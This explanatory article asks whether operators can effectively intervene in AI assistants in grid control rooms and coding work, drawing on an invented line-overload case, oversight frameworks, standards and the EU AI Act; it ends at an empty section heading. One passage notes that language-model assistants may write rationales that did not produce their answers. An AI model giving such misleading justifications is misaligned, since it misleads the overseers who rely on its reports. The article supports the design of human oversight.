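# Whether human operators can effectively intervene in AI-assisted engineering systems

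## What it means to supervise an AI assistant

Engineers have automated power grids, chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear stations for decades, and have usually kept a person in the control room or cockpit to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Some of these systems, along with the software that businesses run on, now have AI assistants, which recommend actions or carry them out under a person's supervision. That person, the operator, has authority to reject, change or stop what the AI assistant does. An intervention is any use of that authority that changes, halts or replaces the AI's action. It is effective only if it follows a real error, comes in time and prevents or reduces the harm. Designers often count the operator as a safeguard, and some laws do too, so it matters whether operators can intervene effectively.

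### A wrong proposal and ten minutes

An invented case serves as the example throughout. In a grid control room, an alarm shows that a high-voltage line, line A, is carrying more power than its rating allows. If nothing changes, protective equipment will disconnect ("trip") the line in ten minutes. The AI assistant proposes opening a circuit breaker at a nearby substation to move part of the power to line B. The proposal is wrong because the assistant's data list another line, C, as in service beside B. A maintenance crew took C out of service that morning, but the crew's log entry never reached those data. Without C, the extra power would overload B as well, and the area could lose both A and B. The operator has ten minutes to recognize that the proposal is wrong and carry out a safe remedy available at a different substation.

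The setting is realistic. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the French grid company RTE, describes operators who reroute power by changing how lines connect. They look for remedies mostly by hand and check them in a simulation tool. TenneT's GridOptions, a real tool that suggests switching actions to grid operators, resembles the invented assistant.

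Some real time limits are not much longer than ten minutes. CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026), a briefing from the California grid operator, sets out what its staff must do when their tools indicate that a failure could cascade through the grid. They have 15 minutes to show that the indication is false, so part of their response time already goes to deciding whether to trust the tools. If they cannot show this, they must contact the company that runs the affected lines and begin initial measures, such as pausing planned outages. Once they declare an emergency of this kind, they have 30 minutes to end it.

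### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed supervisory control, the concept that best describes the operator's position. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defined it as a situation in which a person interprets events with a computer's help and gives subgoals to a computer, which then works automatically to reach them. The supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, discovers when it has failed or finished, intervenes, and learns from experience. Intervening can mean taking manual control or reprogramming the machine. A later version of the list, on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's website, puts diagnosis between monitoring and intervening.

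Sheridan distinguished supervising a computer that controls a system from using a decision aid, which answers questions and gives advice. He compared the decision aid to an organisation's research staff and the controlling computer to its command staff. Decision aids at the time helped with medical diagnosis or geological prospecting, where nobody had to decide within minutes. But Sheridan noted plans to use them in nuclear plants and gas-well emergencies, where decisions are urgent and human safety and large sums of money are at stake.

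When an AI assistant only advises, the operator runs the grid with its help. Once the assistant opens circuit breakers itself, the operator's job changes to supervising a machine that runs part of the grid.

### Who acts, and what happens if the operator does nothing

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews AI systems that act through software and machines. It places an AI's authority on a range from recommending actions, to taking reversible actions under approval, to making changes directly. For supervision, it helps to divide direct changes by whether the operator gets a chance to object first.

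| Arrangement | In the grid example | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only advises | The AI assistant displays its proposal; the operator would have to open the breaker | The bad switching never happens, but line A trips at minute ten |
| The AI acts after approval | The AI assistant prepares the command and waits for a click | Line A trips at minute ten, as above |
| The AI acts unless vetoed | The AI assistant announces that it will open the breaker in two minutes | The breaker opens and line B overloads |
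| The AI acts and reports afterwards | The AI assistant opens the breaker at once and logs the action | Line B is already overloaded and stays so |

The operator can have the same formal authority in every row, but the effects of inattention differ. Under advice or approval, a distracted operator blocks the AI assistant's mistakes by default, along with its good proposals. Under a veto arrangement, the AI assistant's action goes ahead unless the operator objects. When the AI assistant reports afterwards, the operator can only repair an error, and only if someone can reverse the action before it causes harm.

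Acting on an AI's advice is probably different work from approving its actions, though the two look alike in the table. An operator who carries out a switching sequence by hand has several chances to notice something odd, rather than the single chance an "approve" button gives.

### Four steps, any of which can fail

According to Marot and colleagues, making a good decision means attending to the right information and making sense of it, selecting suitable actions while holding back unsuitable ones, and executing the choice in time. An intervention also needs a control that does what the operator expects. In the grid example, any of these four steps can go wrong.

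1. **Noticing the error.** The operator checks the proposal against a screen that also shows line C in service, and finds nothing amiss.
2. **Choosing the right response.** The operator rejects the proposal but opens a different wrong breaker, or rejects it and has no alternative ready.
3. **Acting in time.** The operator finds the safe remedy at minute eleven.
4. **Having a control that works.** The operator presses "reject" after the command has gone out, or sends the right command to a breaker that does not respond.

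An intervention fails if any one of these four steps fails. Suppose, for illustration, that operators complete each step nine times in ten, given that they completed the steps before it. They would then stop about 66% of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) before they do damage. Doing well at the other steps can't make up for a weak one. For example, operators who notice half of the errors can stop at most half of them, even with perfect controls and unlimited time.

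Experience helps operators in some ways but not others. Marot and colleagues expect newer operators to reason slowly through unfamiliar situations and to focus so narrowly that they may miss new information. Experts decide quickly by intuition, but may overlook an unusual detail that should have made them stop and think, such as a line missing from the AI assistant's data.

The third step also depends on the remedy. Switching a line is quick, as Marot and colleagues point out, while starting a power station can take hours. If the only safe remedy in the example were to lower a power station's output, and that took four minutes to work, the operator would have to decide by minute six.

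Zhu and Cai warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The fourth step is easy to take for granted because the button is on the screen.

### Some terms from human-factors research

*Situation awareness* is an operator's knowledge of the system's current state and where it is heading. In the example, it means knowing that line C is out and seeing that line B will therefore overload. Marot and colleagues think adding screens no longer improves it, because operators who must supervise everything across dozens of displays get plenty of information but little indication of what to do.

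*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. An operator shows this bias by approving the recommended switching while the maintenance log open in front of them lists line C's outage. If the operator had no way to learn of the outage, the mistake is not automation bias, and better data would help more than better habits.

*Degree of automation* is how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does. It can be high even when the AI assistant has no authority to act. A tool that collects the measurements, works out the options, discards most of them and displays one has done nearly everything except carry out the action. Marot and colleagues place their proposed assistant closest to "semi-automatic operation" on a five-grade public transport scale that runs from manual driving to trains with no staff aboard.

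*Handover* is the passing of control from the AI to the operator. Suppose an AI assistant has managed the flows on its own all morning, then meets a situation it cannot solve and returns control with six minutes left. The operator must first work out what the assistant has been doing. Marot and colleagues also worry that, over time, operators who rely on persuasive recommendations will lose the expertise they need when those recommendations fail.

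### What is in use and on trial

Two American grid projects show AI assistants that stop at advice. Coding agents, which write and change software, can go further.

The California ISO (CAISO) uses language models to help staff check requests to take lines and power stations out of service, a slower task than handling the ten-minute emergency. These requests are the kind of record that went stale in the invented case. Two CAISO staff members, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the tool, Genie, from the software vendor OATI, looks for anomalies in new requests and recommends next steps from procedures and similar past events, while operators keep the final decision. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* described operators in July 2025 testing four software agents one at a time, including one that reads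 free-text notes for keywords and flags discrepancies.

The tool's progress since then is less clear. CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), still called it a pilot in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that it is now live in production and analyses more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, though the article covers a 2026 conference panel at which Gopinathan presented CAISO's work. CAISO's own May 2026 briefing lists a new AI tool that monitors next-day generating capacity, and describes it as under test. Daily use of the outage agents seems likely, but the evidence for it comes from a vendor.

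Khuhro puts the human workload at about 40 hours of analyst time a day for some 700 new requests, or roughly three and a half minutes per request, against less than a second for the software. OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur told Latitude Media that the project's first measure of success was the time operators spend on reviews. But review times could fall whether reviewers were catching every error in the nightly report or had stopped looking. Khuhro reports that when the panel was asked about critical events that a model misses, part of the answer was that people remain as a second line of defence. However, reviewers have the least reason to open a request that the software has not flagged.

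The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is developing eGridGPT, a language-model assistant for grid control rooms. The paper *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an eleven-step workflow. The operator asks a question, the model combines it with live grid data and drafts recommendations, and a digital twin (a simulation of the physical grid) tests them. The operator can add what-if conditions, such as a communications failure. After further simulation and filtering, the operator sees only the recommendations the system has classed as safe, and makes the decision. eGridGPT cannot carry out its own suggestions, and the paper adds that it is not legally accountable for them.

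The simulation step is a sensible safeguard against a language model's fabrications, but it would not necessarily help the operator in the grid example. If the digital twin used the same outdated record of line C, the bad proposal would pass the safety check, which might make it harder for the operator to doubt.

The evidence so far is of little help in judging whether operators would catch a wrong switching proposal, because it concerns a different task. Choi and colleagues report that the model matched equipment names between real-time and planning models of the grid within minutes, where staff usually need weeks, and that a simulation built on the result behaved much like the one from live operations. Slides from NREL (2025) show what an assistant's error might look like. In a sample answer, a transmission path carrying 2,453 megawatts, with a rating of 3,675, "can increase to 1,224 MW".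 The spare capacity is 1,222 megawatts, and "to" should be "by". The answer may be only a mock-up, but an operator who took it literally would think the limit was half the present flow. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows that the laboratory had an alarm dashboard running on local computers by June 2026. The remaining hurdles Choi lists include extreme cases absent from an AI's training.

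A coding agent is a language model with tools to read a body of software, edit it and run tests. It can work under any of the four arrangements: suggest a change, submit one for an engineer's approval, release one unless somebody objects, or release one and then report it. Its operator has some advantages over the one in the control room, because software teams keep a line-by-line record of each change and can run automatic tests before release. Zhu and Cai judge that a narrow coding agent with those checks may be easier to verify than a more capable general model that operates a user's account by clicking through it.

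Those advantages shrink once the change reaches production, the live system that customers use. Zhu and Cai find stronger evidence for AI systems' widening powers to act than for verification and recovery, where much of the evidence comes from test environments that researchers can reset. An engineer who spots a faulty release can restore the previous version of the code within minutes but may not be able to recover customer records that the faulty version deleted.

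## How the ability to intervene differs from transparency and robustness

Transparency and robustness are properties of the AI assistant. *Transparency* is how far people can see what the AI is doing and why, and *robustness* is how well it keeps performing under faults, disturbances and unfamiliar conditions. Developers can improve both by working on the AI alone. The ability to intervene also depends on the operator, the controls and the speed of the process, so even a transparent and robust assistant can make mistakes that its operator cannot stop.

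### Four conditions for the person in charge

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They derive four conditions from that purpose, and a person must meet all four to reduce risk.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The grid operator has causal power if pressing "reject" keeps the breaker closed and the operator can also carry out the safe remedy at the other substation. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to matter, such as a broken stop button. A "reject" button is also a pseudo-option if it only clears the proposal from the screen after the command has gone out.

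*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. The grid operator needs to know that line C is out, that line B will therefore overload, and that a safe remedy exists elsewhere. If the operator knew only that the proposal was wrong, line A would still trip at minute ten. Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, and this operator doesn't need to know how the assistant computes its proposals.

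*Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind would wander. A grid operator near the end of a double shift might have the maintenance log open and a working button within reach, but still approve the switching without reading the log.

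*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests their proper weight. Professional staff can lack such intentions without any ill will, though employers may take them for granted. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand when they have no good explanation for overruling it. An operator who only vaguely remembers a crew heading out to line C would be in that position. Conflicting duties can have a similar effect. If managers judge the operator by how rarely planned maintenance is delayed, a proposal that protects the day's schedule will look better to the operator than it should.

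In this scheme, epistemic access covers both noticing an error and choosing the right response. Time is not a separate condition, but Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure can undermine knowledge, when a person has seconds to react to a warning, and in extreme cases causal power, when the option to override lasts only a moment. Someone could therefore conclude that the grid operator meets all four conditions without asking whether ten minutes is enough.

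The definitions are also deliberately loose. How much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on the context, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much effectiveness a given context demands. Because they count knowledge as sufficient when it is enough to achieve the person's objectives, anyone can claim after a missed error that the operator did not know enough. The conditions are more useful for identifying what an operator lacks than for proving that an operator meets them all.

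Sterz and colleagues show that transparency covers only a small part of the problem. They list design features and workplace factors that help or hinder each of their four conditions for effective oversight. Tools that make an AI understandable support only one of these, epistemic access. Training is the only item on the list that they expect to help with all four.

### Control and oversight

Sterz and colleagues use "oversight" broadly, to cover intervening while the system runs, reversing its faulty decisions and adjusting its settings. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call all of this supervision and divide it into control and oversight. In their terms, *control* is operational and takes place before or during the AI's operation to prevent failures. *Oversight* either reviews what has already happened or works at the level of policy and governance.

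Under these definitions, the grid operator who rejects the proposal exercises control, and so does an engineer who programs the assistant in advance never to open certain breakers. An auditor exercises oversight by reviewing last month's proposals and finding that crew log entries often fail to reach the assistant's data. The audit could lead to a repair that prevents the next bad proposal, but it doesn't help an operator who has ten minutes to respond to the current one. Manheim and Homewood argue in general that oversight can prevent a failure only through some form of control.

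Manheim and Homewood also recognize "active oversight", in which a person monitors the system in real time and steps in. This is hard to distinguish from an operator's ordinary work, so the boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. They acknowledge the difficulty with the example of an automated factory line that ends in a human quality check, and leave it to management to decide whether the inspector is part of the production system or an outside reviewer of it. A grid company could likewise describe its operator as part of the switching process or as a check on it.

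Most other writers use "human oversight" broadly, to mean the duty to monitor an AI system and act on its risks, including review after the event. Intervention is then the part of oversight that happens while harm can still be prevented. The role of Sheridan's supervisor also included both stepping in and learning from experience. But the narrower terms help prevent the mistake of assuming that oversight includes the ability to intervene. A company with thorough log audits, an appeals process and good incident reports has human oversight under either usage, but may have nobody who can stop the AI. Manheim and Homewood see a similar risk in the phrase "human in the loop", which can describe a person whose job is to approve a decision the software has already made.

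### Three cases in which the properties come apart

Suppose the grid assistant is allowed to act first and report afterwards, and its reports are complete and honest. Within a second of the alarm it opens the breaker, then displays the flows it measured, the alternatives it discarded and its assumption that line C was in service. The operator, who spoke to the maintenance crew that morning, sees the mistake at once, but line B is already overloaded. The explanation will help with the repair and the investigation, but it could not have prevented the overload because it came after the breaker opened. Manheim and Homewood give a car's fuel injection as an example of a process that runs too fast for a person to supervise in real time.

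Suppose instead that the assistant waits for approval and is extremely robust. It copes with failed sensors, storms and gaps in its measurements, and only one proposal in 10,000 is wrong. At 20 proposals a day, that is one wrong proposal about every 500 days, or about one every seven years for each of five operators who share the shifts equally. By then the operators may no longer open the maintenance log before approving, and the newest may never have worked out a switching remedy alone. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational for people to focus on other tasks.

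An assistant that is neither transparent nor robust can be easier to stop. A hypothetical assistant might give no reasons and be wrong one time in five. It too acts only after approval, and because its operators have learned not to trust it, they run every proposal through their own simulation tool with current outage records. On bad days they switch it off and look for remedies by hand. Its mistakes therefore do not reach the grid. According to ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, the ability to control an AI can be important precisely where its techniques cannot offer full explanations or verifiable behaviour.

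### How the three depend on one another

A system can have one of these properties without the others, but each affects the others. Operators cannot correct what they cannot see, so intervention needs some transparency, but the kind matters. The most useful display for the grid operator would show that line C is out of service, rather than how the assistant reasoned. Manheim and Homewood give a similar example of a device that supports oversight, the speedometer, which shows drivers how fast the car is going more accurately than they can sense it.

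An engineer can see every line a coding agent has changed and may still not understand the consequences. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee such changes in real time, because even a system's own developers often do not understand what a change will affect.

Explanations also take time to read. An operator who spends three minutes of a ten-minute emergency reading the assistant's reasons has seven left. Sterz and colleagues add that a person who sees a system's output first tends to notice the information that agrees with it. One possible remedy they mention is to show the output only after the person has reached a judgment. That would be easier to do in the overnight review of outage requests than in such an emergency.

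Robustness can leave the operator more time to intervene. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a survey that covers power systems among other fields, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) stress that an AI should detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for and fall back to something safe. A grid assistant that detected that its outage records were out of date could withhold its proposal when the alarm sounded. The operator would then have the full ten minutes to work on the problem, instead of first having to discover that the proposal on the screen was wrong.

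The stop control must itself be robust. The ISO/IEC controllability specification defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which a system cannot receive or carry out workable instructions, for instance because communication has broken down. If the same network fault kept the crew's log entry from reaching the assistant and the operator's "cancel" from reaching the substation, the assistant would make its error when the operator could not stop it.

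Making an AI assistant more robust can also make its operators less vigilant. Suppose an assistant makes 100 wrong proposals in every 10,000 and operators stop 80 of them, so 20 get through. The developer then cuts the errors to 30, but operators, who now see errors less often, lose the habit of checking and stop only 9. That lets 21 through, one more than before. If the developer had instead cut the errors to 10, only 10 would get through even if operators stopped none. Whether a gain in robustness makes up for lost vigilance depends on the size of each, which can't be known without measuring the operators as well as the AI.

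### Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers the three properties in three consecutive articles, which set requirements for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the legal text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "operator" means a provider, deployer, importer or similar party, rather than the person at the controls, as it does in a control room. A provider develops the system or has it developed, and a deployer, such as a grid company, uses it. The deployer assigns human oversight to the person at the controls.

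*Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that state the levels of accuracy and robustness that testing supports, the foreseeable circumstances that could lower them, and the measures for human oversight. Article 13 therefore requires providers to describe a system's robustness and operators' ability to intervene, which is different from ensuring either.

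Article 14 contains the duty closest to intervention. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
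- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Manheim and Homewood would call most of this "control". Sterz and colleagues match the last two abilities to causal power and self-control. They match understanding and interpreting the system to epistemic access, and find little in the article that corresponds to fitting intentions.

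The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets requirements for the machine itself. Systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, which providers may achieve through backups and fail-safe plans.

If the grid assistant counted as high-risk, all three articles would be relevant to the missing log entry for line C. Under Article 15, a regulator could ask whether the assistant should have coped with records that no longer matched the grid. Under Article 13, the regulator could ask whether the instructions warned the grid company how heavily the assistant relies on those records. Under Article 14, the question would be whether the operator in the control room had the means to recognize the bad proposal and override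 it. A provider could do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

Sterz and colleagues point out that the list of abilities in Article 14 includes interpreting the system's output but nothing about its input. In this example, a wrong input misled the assistant. Article 13 provides for the instructions to include specifications of the input data, where appropriate. But an operator who reads in the manual what kind of outage data the assistant uses still won't learn that today's entry for line C is out of date.

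The stop button also suits some systems better than others. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a factory robot, which a worker can usually make safe by stopping it. The grid has no equivalent stopped state, so the operator still has to make it safe after the AI has halted safely. If the operator halts the assistant and does nothing more, line A remains overloaded and trips at minute ten.

According to Article 14, oversight should deal in particular with risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. This is sensible as a second line of defence, but it leaves operators to catch the errors that the robustness measures missed. Some of those errors will be hard for people to see for the same reason they were hard for the machine to avoid. For example, the same stale record may feed both the assistant and the operator's screen.

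None of the three articles sets a minimum time for the person to respond or a share of errors that the person must catch. Sterz and colleagues expect that standards bodies and courts will have to work out what "effectively", the central word in Article 14, requires. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15.

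None of the three articles applies directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. For other high-risk systems, the transparency duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

### The definitions in technical standards

Standards bodies draw the same distinctions. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) gives robustness, controllability and transparency separate headings within its discussion of trustworthiness. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning, and ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, uses the same definition, citing the 2022 standard as its source.

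TS 8200 defines an AI system as controllable if it represents its state to the controller well enough for control to be possible, and if it accepts and executes the controller's instructions and changes state as a result. The definition therefore includes a modest form of transparency, which covers the system's state but not the reasons for its choices.

The grid assistant would meet both conditions if it displayed "command pending" and obeyed "cancel", even with nobody in the room. In TS 8200, the controller can be another piece of software, so an AI can be controllable without any person being able to step in. ISO/IEC describe controllability as a "technical prerequisite of human oversight", which seems right.

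Related standards offer usable wording for transparency and robustness. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, treats transparency as communicating appropriate information about the system to relevant stakeholders, as quoted in *Transparency*, an entry on arc42's software-quality reference site. This information can include components, design choices and assumptions. A standard on neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023) associates robustness with a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under varying conditions.

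In the same quality model, the term closest to effective intervention is "intervenability". The definition quoted in arc42's *Intervenability* is that an operator can intervene in an AI system's functioning in time to prevent harm or hazard.

Road-vehicle engineers use "controllability" in yet another sense. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, follows the safety standard ISO 26262 in defining it as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the drivers, passengers or bystanders involved.

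| Term | What it describes | Does the definition include acting in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Appropriate information about the AI reaches the relevant people | No |
| Robustness | The AI maintains its performance as conditions vary | No |
| Controllability, in AI standards | The AI allows a person or another system to intervene | No |
| Intervenability | An operator intervenes in time to prevent harm | Yes |
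| Controllability, in road-vehicle safety | The people involved avoid a specified harm by reacting in time | Yes |

The two meanings of controllability could confuse engineers from different fields who assess the same product. An AI specialist could certify a driving assistant as controllable after checking that it reports its state and obeys the brake pedal. A vehicle-safety engineer would also want to know whether drivers brake soon enough. The vehicle-safety meaning is more useful for judging whether operators can intervene, because it depends on the operator as well as the machine.

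Researchers also classify intervention in different ways. Al-Refai and colleagues treat robustness and transparency as separate dimensions of trustworthiness, as the standards do, but they put "human override pathways" under accountability. That group also includes tamper-evident logs and documented software versions, which people need to reconstruct an event. An assessor who followed this grouping might confirm that an override exists and leaves a record without measuring how long people take to use it.

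### Whether transparency helps operators intervene

If operators fail because they cannot see what automation is doing, showing them more should help. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested this with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room connected to a model of the whole plant. The design principle is that displays should let operators directly observe such things as the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects.

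The first two experiments dealt with the automation of individual components, including controllers, protective functions and interlocks (which block an action while it is unsafe). Crews appeared to perform better when the displays made this automation visible, as the principle predicts.

In their third experiment, Skraaning and Jamieson tested automation that took over control of plant operations by carrying out operating procedures. Dedicated displays showed what it was doing. This time the benefits did not appear, and the researchers advise designers not to assume that the principle extends to automation that acts as an agent.

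The difference may come from how much the operator has to check. An interlock usually has a short explanation, such as the pressure being too high for the valve to open. Once the display shows this, the operator knows what to do. To judge whether automation is carrying out a procedure correctly, the operator has to know which procedure applies, which step comes next and whether the plant is responding as it should. That is most of the work of running the procedure by hand, and a clearer display does not remove it. An AI assistant that plans and executes a switching sequence poses the same difficulty, so the least encouraging of the three experiments is probably the most relevant to it.

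The comparison is limited evidence because the third experiment differed from the others in both the type of automation and its use of dedicated agent displays, and either might account for the result. Failure to reproduce a benefit also does not prove that there is none. Crews may run a plant more smoothly with clear displays and still miss a wrong action by the automation, so better crew performance does not necessarily mean that they catch more of its errors. The experiments do rule out treating success with interlocks as evidence about agents.

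More recent designs give operators more specific explanations. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes an interface built for AI systems that diagnose abnormal plant conditions. The interface shows several candidate diagnoses with confidence levels and the plant variables that contributed to them. It also shows whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the relevant abnormal operating procedure, whether the sensor signals appear valid, and how much time remains before the plant trips.

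The last two items would have been the most valuable in the grid example, and neither explains the AI. A validity check might have flagged the record for line C as out of date. A countdown would have shown the operator when to stop investigating and act. Cho and Lee chose the contents by working through the mental steps of diagnosis and the errors people can make at each, such as missing an alarm among many others or misjudging the time available. The design therefore seems more likely to support intervention than a general explanation of how the model works.

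The interface could work against that aim because it puts the leading diagnosis in a yellow panel, for recognition at a glance, and the operator must select the panel to see the other candidates. Under time pressure, some operators will probably not select it. Cho and Lee designed and implemented the interface but did not test it with crews, so it is unknown whether operators would catch more wrong diagnoses with it.

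Assistants built on language models raise a further problem. They can write out intermediate steps before they respond, and a supervisor can read these for signs of error, but the steps may leave out much of what produced the answer. A model might also write a justification that fits the answer but did not lead to it. A coherent written rationale is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is right.

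Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish accounts that merely rationalize an outcome from explanations that give people evidence they can test. For example, "Line B has spare capacity" is hard to check in a hurry, but an operator can compare "This proposal assumes that line C is in service, according to a record last updated at 06:00" with the maintenance log, even if the explanation omits other parts of the model's reasoning.

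## The view that operators can intervene if the system is designed for it

The most optimistic view is that operators can intervene well if designers and employers plan for it. When an operator misses an error, supporters of this view look first at the operator's working conditions. For example, a grid company might install an AI assistant, add an "approve" button and make the operator already on shift responsible for the assistant's mistakes. If that operator has no current outage records, has never practised rejecting a proposal and expects trouble for delaying one, a missed error is weak evidence of what operators can do.

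A few changes could give the operator in the grid example a much better chance of intervening effectively, without requiring unusual alertness. Maintenance crews could report outages straight to the operator's screen, and the assistant could display the records behind each proposal. Operators could rehearse remedies for an overload on line A, and managers could promise to back anyone who rejects a proposal in good faith.

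### The task and its oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn this view into a framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar and draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation must assign and train particular people. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

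The framework has two main layers. The *task layer* contains the job, the AI, any people who do the job with it, and the rules they work under. The *oversight layer* contains the separate job of reducing the AI's risks, with its own people, tools and rules. In the grid example, relieving line A belongs to the task layer, and checking whether the assistant is right about line C belongs to the oversight layer.

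One person can work in both layers, as the grid operator does. Describing the layers separately is still useful because it shows that the company expects one person to do two jobs in ten minutes.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further:

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they cause harm. The operator who rejects the bad proposal is doing this.
- *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns and changes the AI or the way people work with it. An audit of past proposals might lead engineers to repair the link between the crew log and the assistant.
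- *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer might order that repair and check that it happens.

The most persuasive part of the framework is probably that people can pass problems from one layer to another. An operator who notices a stale record can alert the engineers, who can repair the data connection and so protect every shift, not only the one with a vigilant operator.

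For real-time oversight, Gaube and colleagues build on the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, but list as a separate condition that the person has a workable action available when they need it. A grid operator might meet every other condition and fail this one if the only safe remedy took too long, say fifteen minutes.

### Three aims of increasing difficulty

According to Gaube and colleagues, oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways. The least demanding is a safe handover when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The next, *error detection*, requires the person to notice when the AI behaves inadequately and decide whether to override it. The most demanding, *synergy*, requires the person and the AI to perform better together than either would alone.

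Synergy is difficult because operators can also do harm by intervening. Suppose an assistant is right in 95 cases out of 100 and an operator working alone is right in 90. If the operator corrects three of the assistant's five errors but also replaces four of its good proposals with bad ones, together they make 94 good decisions, one fewer than the assistant would have made alone.

### Six kinds of intervention

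A company that designs for intervention has to decide what operators should be able to do. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes a range of options between letting an AI run and shutting it down. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for a temporary change, after which the AI resumes its normal work, and calls a permanent change a *reconfiguration*.

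Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require, particularly planning. The levels apply both to AI that controls a process continuously, such as a self-driving car, and to AI that makes separate decisions, such as what a warehouse should order. The table shows the levels for the grid example.

| Level | What the operator does | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects a decision or pauses the AI for a while | Rejects the switching and pauses new proposals until someone has checked the outage records |
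| 2 | Changes the decision or takes detailed control | Opens the right breaker at the other substation by hand |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the present case | Marks line C as out of service and has the assistant calculate again |
| 4 | Makes such a change to explore its effects | Tests the original proposal with line C out, to see whether line B overloads |
| 5 | Makes a change that applies later | Tells the assistant to leave line C out of its plans until the crew finishes tonight |
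| 6 | Adjusts several connected processes and watches for side effects | Applies the outage to plans for nearby substations and checks that their remedies do not conflict |

A stop button is only a crude version of the first level. It would prevent the bad switching, but the operator would lose the assistant's help in finding a safe remedy. Correcting the record for line C could remove the hazard and keep that help. Changing a threshold can also be the right intervention. If a storm made the grid less predictable, the operator could have the assistant keep more spare capacity on each line for the next three hours.

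Herrmann adds that people hesitate to use an emergency stop when restarting is slow or costly, and may let a doubtful process run instead. Operators may also forget to turn a system back on after switching it off. This occasionally happens to truck drivers who turn off automatic emergency braking near highway entrances, where merging cars can trigger it needlessly. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends automatic braking for a set time and signals when it is active again.

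If the grid assistant resumed automatically after fifteen minutes and nobody had corrected its data, it could make the same bad proposal to a colleague who didn't know about the first one. Herrmann also suggests that a system might end an intervention that could lead to danger. An assistant with an outdated record could classify the operator's correct action as dangerous, so this feature would need an independent source of data.

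The other requirements are easier to accept. Herrmann wants operators to see what an intervention will do, who is in control at each moment, and how to undo a change. The system should also record interventions, because repeated similar interventions suggest the AI needs reconfiguring. Many employees will reject an AI's output only if their organisation protects or encourages such decisions.

Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test the levels on operators. Their order may not hold in every control room. For example, a new operator might need less effort to mark one line as out of service (level 3) than to work out a switching remedy by hand (level 2). Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, which makes its benefits hard to study.

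### Experiments in a simulated formaldehyde plant

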